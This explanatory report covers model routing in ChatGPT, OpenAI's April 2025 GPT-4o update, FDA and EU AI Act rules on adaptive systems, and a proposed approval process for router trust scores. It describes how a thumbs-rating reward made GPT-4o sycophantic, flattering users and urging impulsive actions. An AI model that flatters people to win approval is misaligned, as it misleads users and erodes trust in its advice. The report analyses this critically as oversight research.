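Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare two mortgages, distrusts the fast model's answer, and switches to the reasoning model to ask again. Her switch suggests that the router should have chosen the reasoning model, without her having to rate anything. The log now also contains both models' answers to the same question, whereas bandit feedback normally includes only the chosen model's answer. But the log contains such pairs only for questions where a user was dissatisfied with the first answer.

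The behaviour of a user who never switches is harder to interpret, because he may be satisfied or may not know that he has a choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most users don't know that the models differ, and those who do often can't tell which one suits their question. At launch, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed the menu for choosing between GPT-5's models as a feature of the paid plans, so paying customers probably made most of the switches.

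The resulting error could be large. Suppose the fast model answers 1,000 questions, 200 of them badly. If only 5% of users know how to switch, and they do so after every bad answer, the log will contain ten switches. A system that assumed every other user was satisfied would estimate the failure rate at 1% instead of 20%. The estimate would be even lower if some of the users who know how to switch didn't recognise a bad answer, because someone who believes a fluent mistake has no reason to switch.

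OpenAI didn't define "preference rates". The term probably refers to comparisons in which users see two answers and pick one. Such votes can reward formatting and agreement, as earlier examples showed. Waiting time further complicates a comparison between a fast and a slow model. It hardly matters if both answers are on the screen when the user votes, but in ordinary use it may matter more than the quality of the answer. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of its reasoning model because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". The change may have been sensible, but a preference for speed doesn't show that the faster answers were as good.

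Measured correctness is the only one of the three signals that doesn't depend on what users like. But it works only for answers that someone can check, such as calculations or code, and not for most writing. OpenAI hasn't explained which answers it checked or how. If it could check only some subjects, the router would have had to rely on users' model switches and preferences for the rest.

The signals can also disagree, in which case their weights decide the outcome. Take an invented type of question:

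| Model | Users prefer its answer | Its answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 55% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 45% | 85% |

Suppose the router gives preference a weight of w and correctness a weight of 1 − w. The fast model then scores 0.70 − 0.15w and the reasoning model 0.85 − 0.40w. The scores are equal at w = 0.6. The router picks the reasoning model when w is lower and the fast model when w is higher, although the answers have not changed.

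OpenAI never published the weights, how often it updated the router, or whether anyone had to approve a new version before users got it. "Continuously" could mean every few minutes or every few weeks. It is also not known whether the router sometimes sent questions to the model it was less likely to choose, to learn from the results.

It is therefore unclear whether the router had a feedback loop like those described earlier. No source documents one in ChatGPT, and manual switches and correctness tests could have limited any such loop.

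### Complaints at launch

Many users were angry as soon as GPT-5 appeared. OpenAI had removed older models such as GPT-4o without warning, and some suspected that the router was sending their questions to cheaper models. Platformer argues that users have little reason to let a company choose a model for them, because platforms will push the cheapest option whenever they can. Its author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

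People also complained about inconsistency. Anand Chowdhary, co-founder of an AI sales software company, told Goldman that the system felt like magic when the routing worked and broken when it didn't. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which contradicted each other, but he couldn't confirm this.

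OpenAI responded within days. It brought back GPT-4o, raised the limits on reasoning, said it had fixed faulty routing, and promised to show which model was answering. It also added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Altman expected most people to stay with Auto.

These complaints are weak evidence of how often the router chose wrongly. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, thought people were upset mainly because GPT-5 didn't feel like a big improvement. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One Reddit user, whose post got 10,000 upvotes, wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Someone like that might have disliked both GPT-5 models, in which case no routing decision would have satisfied them. If the router's training counted every change of model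 as a sign of bad routing, it would also have counted users who went back to GPT-4o for its warmth.

In September, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system could move individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. As Turley describes it, the switch depends on the topic of the message and not on user ratings.

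### Why OpenAI removed the router

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record how automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models gradually disappeared:

| Date | Plans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Free and Go, the low-cost plan | OpenAI removes automatic switching; the fast model becomes the default |
| 17 March 2026 | Plus, Pro and plans for organisations | Automatic switching becomes an option in a settings menu |
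| 10 June 2026 | Plus and Pro | Users decide whether "Instant" may switch to "Medium" thinking |
| 14 September 2026 | Plus and Pro | OpenAI retires automatic switching, except for safety |

OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice". Free users could still select the reasoning model by hand. WIRED reported other reasons, which The Decoder summarises. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

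The Decoder adds that reasoning is expensive. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the December change as a way to save money.

Speed, cost and preference all favour the fast model, so we can't tell from the removal alone which mattered most, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that would separate them. The reported reasons don't include the router failing to identify which questions needed reasoning. Even if it had identified them all correctly, it could still have lost users who didn't want to wait.

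According to Altman's figures, few people used reasoning when they had to ask for it. That supports the doubts about switching as a signal, since it is unlikely that 93% of Plus subscribers never had a question that would have benefited from reasoning. But the increase doesn't prove that the router chose correctly, since it may have come from sending easy questions to the slow model and making users wait needlessly.

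### What ChatGPT does now

By late October 2026, most users chose for themselves how much ChatGPT should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider for paying users that runs from Instant to more thorough settings. Free and Go users get a fast, inexpensive model called Luna and can press "Think" for harder questions. Business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected. OpenAI doesn't say there whether this automatic setting learns from user signals.

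The same model, GPT-6 Sol, now handles every level on the slider except the highest, Pro, so the user mostly chooses how long one model thinks, not which model answers. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 plan to soon combine the fast model, the reasoning model and the router into a single model. The router used to decide how much thinking each question needed. Most users now make that decision themselves again, though they may not know which questions are hard.

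### How thumbs ratings entered the reward

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model itself, not a router. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model is trained. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a set of reward signals rates them. Training then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules of behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

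The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simple version of the arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan, and the total reward for an answer is

reward = (1 − v) × primary signal + v × thumbs signal

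where v is the weight of the thumbs ratings. With invented values for two possible answers, the totals are:

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Reward at v = 0.2 | Reward at v = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Once v exceeds one third, training favours praise. The primary signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin, but its weight is now too small to determine the outcome.

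The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. In the example, thumbs ratings with a weight of 0.2 are harmless as long as the primary signal has a weight of 0.8. Suppose another change cuts the primary signal's weight to 0.3 and gives the other 0.5 to a signal that scores both answers equally. The honest answer would still win without the thumbs ratings, but with them praise wins by 0.36 to 0.34 on the two original signals, a reversal that testing each change separately would miss.

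OpenAI has not published the weights, and its two accounts do not make it entirely clear what was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models. OpenAI doesn't explain how that earlier use differed from the signal it added in April.

Training on ratings can do more damage than routing on them. A router that rewards agreement will settle on the most agreeable agent available without changing it, whereas training can make a model more agreeable than any existing one. In principle, the new answers could then attract more thumbs-up ratings and push the next round of training further in the same direction. OpenAI's accounts describe a single update, not a repeating cycle.

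### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, using prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran a small A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

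OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before deployment measured it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

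A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test couldn't have settled the matter, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had made the model better at winning users' approval, and the test confirmed that it did. The same would happen if the vendor of an expenses agent retrained it on thumbs ratings and the new version began to approve doubtful claims. If the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 70% to 73%, with 10,000 ratings for each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 1.3 percentage points. The increase would almost certainly be real, but the ratings wouldn't show that the agent's advice had become worse.

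A much smaller audit by the accounts department, like the one suggested earlier, could show it. If the accountants grade 500 random answers from each version and the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 70%, that drop would be nearly four times its standard error.

Longer trials with users would help in some cases. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Tracking long-term satisfaction could reveal flattery that people come to regret, for example when the business fails, but it would not reveal flattery they go on enjoying or bad advice whose consequences they never trace back to ChatGPT.

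### The withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company watched early use and internal signals over the following two days, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

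OpenAI watched user feedback among other signals over the weekend, so users helped expose the problem that the A/B test had missed. OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of feedback this was. Written complaints can describe what is wrong with an answer, which can't be seen from an average of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The full release also reached far more people than the trial. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a rare bad reaction would have produced many reports.

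OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the earlier version. An operator that keeps snapshots of old scores can reverse a routing change the same way, and probably faster, since it only has to restore a table of scores. Rolling back limits how long the damage lasts, but users still receive bad answers until someone notices the problem.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

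In its longer account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

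OpenAI now announces even small changes of tone. In March 2026, for instance, it reported that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". For a voice update in June 2025, OpenAI listed known limitations, including occasional drops in audio quality. But its announcements of updates to its Instant models in February, March, May and June 2026 describe improvements and list no limitations, so OpenAI has kept that promise only in part.

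The evidence on testing is less clear. The GPT-5 system card claims significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy", but doesn't show whether a bad test result would have stopped the release. OpenAI mentions "early testers" in its announcement of GPT-5.2, but doesn't say who they were or whether their objections could have delayed it. Release notes are also unlikely to show blocked launches, since they mostly record what a company has released.

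In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. This signal did not depend on users' approval, but it appeared only after release. OpenAI took longer to correct a mistake in its January 2026 change to thinking times. It had accidentally also shortened the "Extended" setting, which people select when they want a more thorough answer, and restored it 25 days later.

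In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give users more control over the model's personality and to explore more democratic ways of setting its default behaviour. By the end of 2025, users could choose among several styles and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. In September 2025, OpenAI revised parts of the Model Spec using public comments. These steps let people express what they want more precisely than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does, but they don't test whether a warmer model is also more willing to endorse a bad plan.

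OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June 2026 and said the model should adapt better when users push back on an answer, instead of repeating its original approach. This helps when the user has found a mistake, but the model should keep its original answer if it was right. The announcement doesn't mention a test that separates the two cases. Such a test would need questions with known answers and a user who objects to the correct one.

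## Medical-device and EU rules: approving changes before a system adapts

OpenAI released its GPT-4o update after weighing some testers' doubts against good ratings from users. A medical-device maker in the United States can instead agree with the regulator beforehand on which changes it may make and what test results each must achieve. The European Union's AI Act treats changes fixed in advance similarly, and it also has a rule on feedback loops.

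### The American change control plan

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before they go on sale, including software that looks for signs of disease. A significant change to such a device normally requires a new application, called a marketing submission. This is slow for software that its maker retrains every few months, so a December 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission.

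The current guidance on these plans for AI, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It replaced a longer-discussed version of December 2024, and The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that the agency took out references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The recommended plan still has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also specifies whether software or a person will apply the change, and whether every device gets it or only some sites.
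- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker fixes the pass marks before running the tests.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.

*Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar transcript, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's change plan allows the maker to retrain the software for speed, as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. The retrained version processes images 20% faster and is as accurate as before, so the maker can release it and only has to document the change. The plan doesn't cover using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, so the maker needs a new submission for that.

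A planned change that fails its test will also usually need a new submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the exemption covers only changes made exactly as the plan prescribes. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024), a device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can seize it or seek an injunction. Rewriting the plan generally requires a new submission too.

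Makers don't have to use a plan. A plan may include automatic updates, and FDA staff recommend that the maker set clear boundaries for them. Suppose a hospital's software sends each scan to one of three detection models. Its plan could let the software move up to 10% of scans a month from one model to another, as long as accuracy, measured against confirmed diagnoses, doesn't fall. The plan would not cover adding a fourth model or scoring the models by doctors' thumbs-up instead of by confirmed diagnoses.

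The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device. The same comparison is useful for any router that changes often. If each of ten releases is one percentage point worse than the one before, each drop may look harmless, but comparing the tenth release with the original would show a drop of ten points.

### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, if these systems continue to learn after release, their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must prevent "possibly biased outputs" from affecting later input, or make this as unlikely as they can. Providers must also mitigate any feedback loops that remain.

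The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* illustrates this with a hiring assistant that is biased against one group of applicants. Retraining the assistant on its own past decisions can increase the bias. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats such loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives after training differ from its training data.

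A router's choices likewise determine which ratings it gets. It is less clear whether lock-in after one unlucky rating involves a "biased output", since every rating in the expenses example was honest. The provision isn't yet in force for any system, so no court has applied it. A cautious provider would assume it covers lock-in, and could point to the router's exploration as a mitigation.

The EU AI Act treats changes agreed in advance much like those in an FDA plan. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, if its provider substantially modifies it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, this applies to any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and to a change of purpose. Under the exception on the Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to a system that continues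 to learn isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the first assessment and the technical documentation describes it.

The main difference is who checks the plan. FDA reviewers read it before the device goes on sale. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics and regulated products, an EU provider does its own conformity assessment, although authorities can ask for the documents later.

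Neither law requires a person to approve every new score. Under Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, the people in charge of a system in use must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For a router, this would mean at least that someone can take an agent out of service.

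Providers also have to monitor their systems after release. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is partly because of the risks of continued learning, and providers should also report serious incidents to the authorities. Each provider needs a written monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027.

### Dates and scope

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those requirements were due to apply.

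| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A routine score update would probably not count as a significant design change, but adding live learning to a router that had none might.

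The expenses assistant most likely falls outside both sets of rules. It isn't a medical device, and answering questions about hotel breakfasts isn't among the listed fields. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples.

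The same router could become part of a high-risk system if the company used it to send job applications to one of three agents that rank candidates. An applicant's chances would then depend partly on which agent the router picked. A company that only bought the software may become its provider if it puts its own name on the system, changes the system's purpose or substantially modifies it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025).

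The 2026 amendments narrow one route into the high-risk category. AI can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, but a component intended only to optimise performance or make a service more efficient no longer counts as a safety component. A router that only speeds up a machine's help function is therefore not high-risk on this ground, while the recruiter's system is still high-risk because it is used in recruitment. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

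### A release process for trust scores

An operator can use the same method without any legal duty to do so. For a router, it could work like this:

1. The router uses a score snapshot, which also records the version of each agent.
2. Software calculates new scores as ratings arrive, but the router doesn't use them yet.
3. At a fixed date, the operator compares the current and proposed snapshots, both on logged queries and on new ones that independent graders check.
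4. A limit fixes how many percentage points any agent's exposure may gain or lose in one release.
5. A named person approves or refuses the proposal and writes down why.
6. The operator introduces the new shares in stages and can restore the old snapshot at any stage.
7. For each query, a log records the snapshot, the chosen agent and its chance of being chosen.

The last item lets the operator weight logged ratings as bandit routers do. The operator still needs new answers for kinds of query that an agent never received.

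Recording the agents' versions matters because an agent can change while its score is frozen. *Human Feedback Loop for AI Systems*, from FINOS, an organisation for open-source software in finance, lists silent changes by model providers among the threats. If agent B's vendor ships a faulty update, restoring last month's scores also restores B's good score, so the operator has to go back to the old version of B or stop using B.

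### How many answers to grade

Suppose graders find that 150 of 200 answers are good. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

so the true quality could be anywhere from about 69% to 81%. To find out whether a new snapshot gives worse answers than the old one, the graders need a sample from each. The number of answers per version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

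Here p is the quality and d is the drop they want to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With p = 0.75 and d = 0.02, the graders need about 7,350 answers per version. The expenses assistant gets 1,000 questions a month, so collecting that many answers would take more than seven months.

With 200 answers per version, the same test would detect a two-point drop only about 7% of the time, so finding "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that no such drop had occurred.

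Limiting how many queries a release can move reduces the number of answers graders need. If a release moves 20% of queries from A to B, the other 80% don't need comparing because they keep the same agent. Overall quality can then fall by two points only if B is ten points worse than A on the queries that move. To detect a ten-point difference, the graders need about 294 answers from each agent.

### An invented release for three agents

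In this invented case, agents A, B and C share the 1,000 monthly questions. The router sends 80% to the agent with the highest approved score and 10% to each of the others, choosing the questions at random. A has the highest score in the current snapshot.

The operator has fixed two rules in advance. No agent's share may change by more than 20 points in one release, and an agent may gain share only if its answers are at least as accurate as those of the agent it replaces. All three agents answer the same 300 randomly chosen questions, and the accounts department grades the answers without knowing which agent wrote them. Employees see only the answer from the agent the router chose.

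| Agent | Share now | New score from user ratings | Share the new scores would give | Correct answers out of 300 | Approved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.71 | 10% | 213 (71%) | 60% |
| B | 10% | 0.78 | 10% | 237 (79%) | 30% |
| C | 10% | 0.84 | 80% | 183 (61%) | 10% |

Users like C best, but the accountants find that it approves doubtful claims. B was right on 45 questions that A got wrong, and A was right on 21 that B got wrong. This puts B eight points ahead, with a margin of error of about five. The head of accounts, the named approver, refuses to promote C and moves a fifth of the questions from A to B.

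If the accountants' figures are correct, employees now get 708 good answers a month, and the approved release raises this to 724. If the router had simply followed the new scores, the number would have fallen to 638.

B's share rises to 15% in the first week, which gives it about 35 questions. That is enough to detect an agent that gets half of them wrong, but not one that is slightly worse than expected. If B passes, its share rises to 30% over the rest of the month.

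B needs three more monthly releases to reach 80%. If B is eight points better than A, these limited releases will produce 72 fewer good answers than switching at once. But if the sample was misleading and B is eight points worse, an immediate switch would lose 56 good answers in the first month, while the limited release would lose at most 16.

### The case against waiting

AWS argues that agents that improve as they are used outperform agents frozen at deployment, although it cites no measurements. It also calls for detecting problems in near real time in its guidance.

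A frozen score is dangerous because it does not change when an agent's quality drops. Suppose B has reached its 80% share when a faulty update cuts its quality from 79% to 40%. Employees then get about ten more bad answers a day. If the operator revises scores once a month and the fault appears halfway through, employees get about 150 extra bad answers before the next release. Arena's Max, which Arena retrains only periodically, would face the same problem if it had no other safeguard.

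An operator can monitor agents daily without changing their scores daily, because the router can keep using an approved snapshot. AWS recommends sending serious reports, such as a claim that an agent did something dangerous, straight to a person, and collecting minor ones for review over several days. Otherwise, reviewers can miss the few reports that matter among many automatic alerts. The operator should also link each report to the version of the agent that caused it.

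### Scores that fall at once but rise only after review

One compromise lets a trust score fall automatically with bad ratings but requires approval before it can rise. In the earlier example of a faulty update, B would lose the lead after about 32 ratings, as quickly as under continuous scoring.

The one-way rule also penalizes agents for bad luck. Even if an agent's quality never changes, its score goes up and down as ratings arrive. A chance dip normally corrects itself soon, but under this rule the router keeps using the lowest score the agent has reached since its last review.

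This hurts agents with short records most. Suppose an established agent and a newcomer both answer 75% of questions well and start the month with a score of 0.75. The established agent has 1,000 old ratings and gets 160 new ones, while the newcomer has 20 and gets another 20. By a rough calculation, the established agent's score ends the month about 0.004 too low on average, and the newcomer's about 0.04 too low. The newcomer then loses exposure despite being equally good, as in lock-in.

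The rule also makes sabotage easier. If an agent has 75 good ratings out of 100, 20 false thumbs-down immediately cut its score from 0.75 to 0.625. Twenty honest thumbs-up after that would not raise its score until someone approves the increase.

An alarm avoids most of this. The operator leaves the score alone and checks each new batch of 20 ratings. If ten or fewer are good, the router cuts the agent's share of queries to the minimum and a person investigates the same day. An agent with 80% good ratings would set off the alarm in 0.26% of batches. If its quality fell to 40%, the first full batch after the drop would have an 87% chance of setting it off. At 40 ratings a day, the operator would get a false alarm about once every six months and would usually catch the fault within a day.

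The alarm misses smaller declines. If quality falls from 80% to 70%, a batch sets it off less than 5% of the time, so the operator has to find such a drop at the regular review. An attacker can still trigger the alarm with false ratings, but the person who investigates can restore the agent's share without rebuilding its score first.

The alarm is an automatic change with fixed limits, so a provider that needs legal approval could include it in its change plan, along with the threshold and the reduced share.

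### What reviewers can catch

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often human approvers notice a faulty score update. Research on related tasks suggests that this depends heavily on what they see. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, more than half of the customer-service conversations that readers found satisfactory had failed. An approver who reads only sample answers could easily make the same mistake with agent C. The accountants in the invented release, by contrast, had the company's policy to check against.

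An approver also needs the power to refuse a change, but the FINOS control for financial firms doesn't require anyone to approve a change before it takes effect. It requires systems to let people rate, correct or reject an agent's output, and the firm must be able to review this feedback and use it when changing the system. A bank could probably comply with a router that updates its scores after every vote, as long as staff can read the votes later.

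Regular approvals can become a formality, especially if the software recommends "approve" every month and is nearly always right. The operator can test for this by occasionally submitting a proposal with a planted fault, such as a high score that rests on one person's ratings, and blocking its release whatever the approver decides. Such tests give only a rough measure unless the operator runs many. An approver who catches nine of ten planted faults might have a true detection rate from about 56% to almost 100%.
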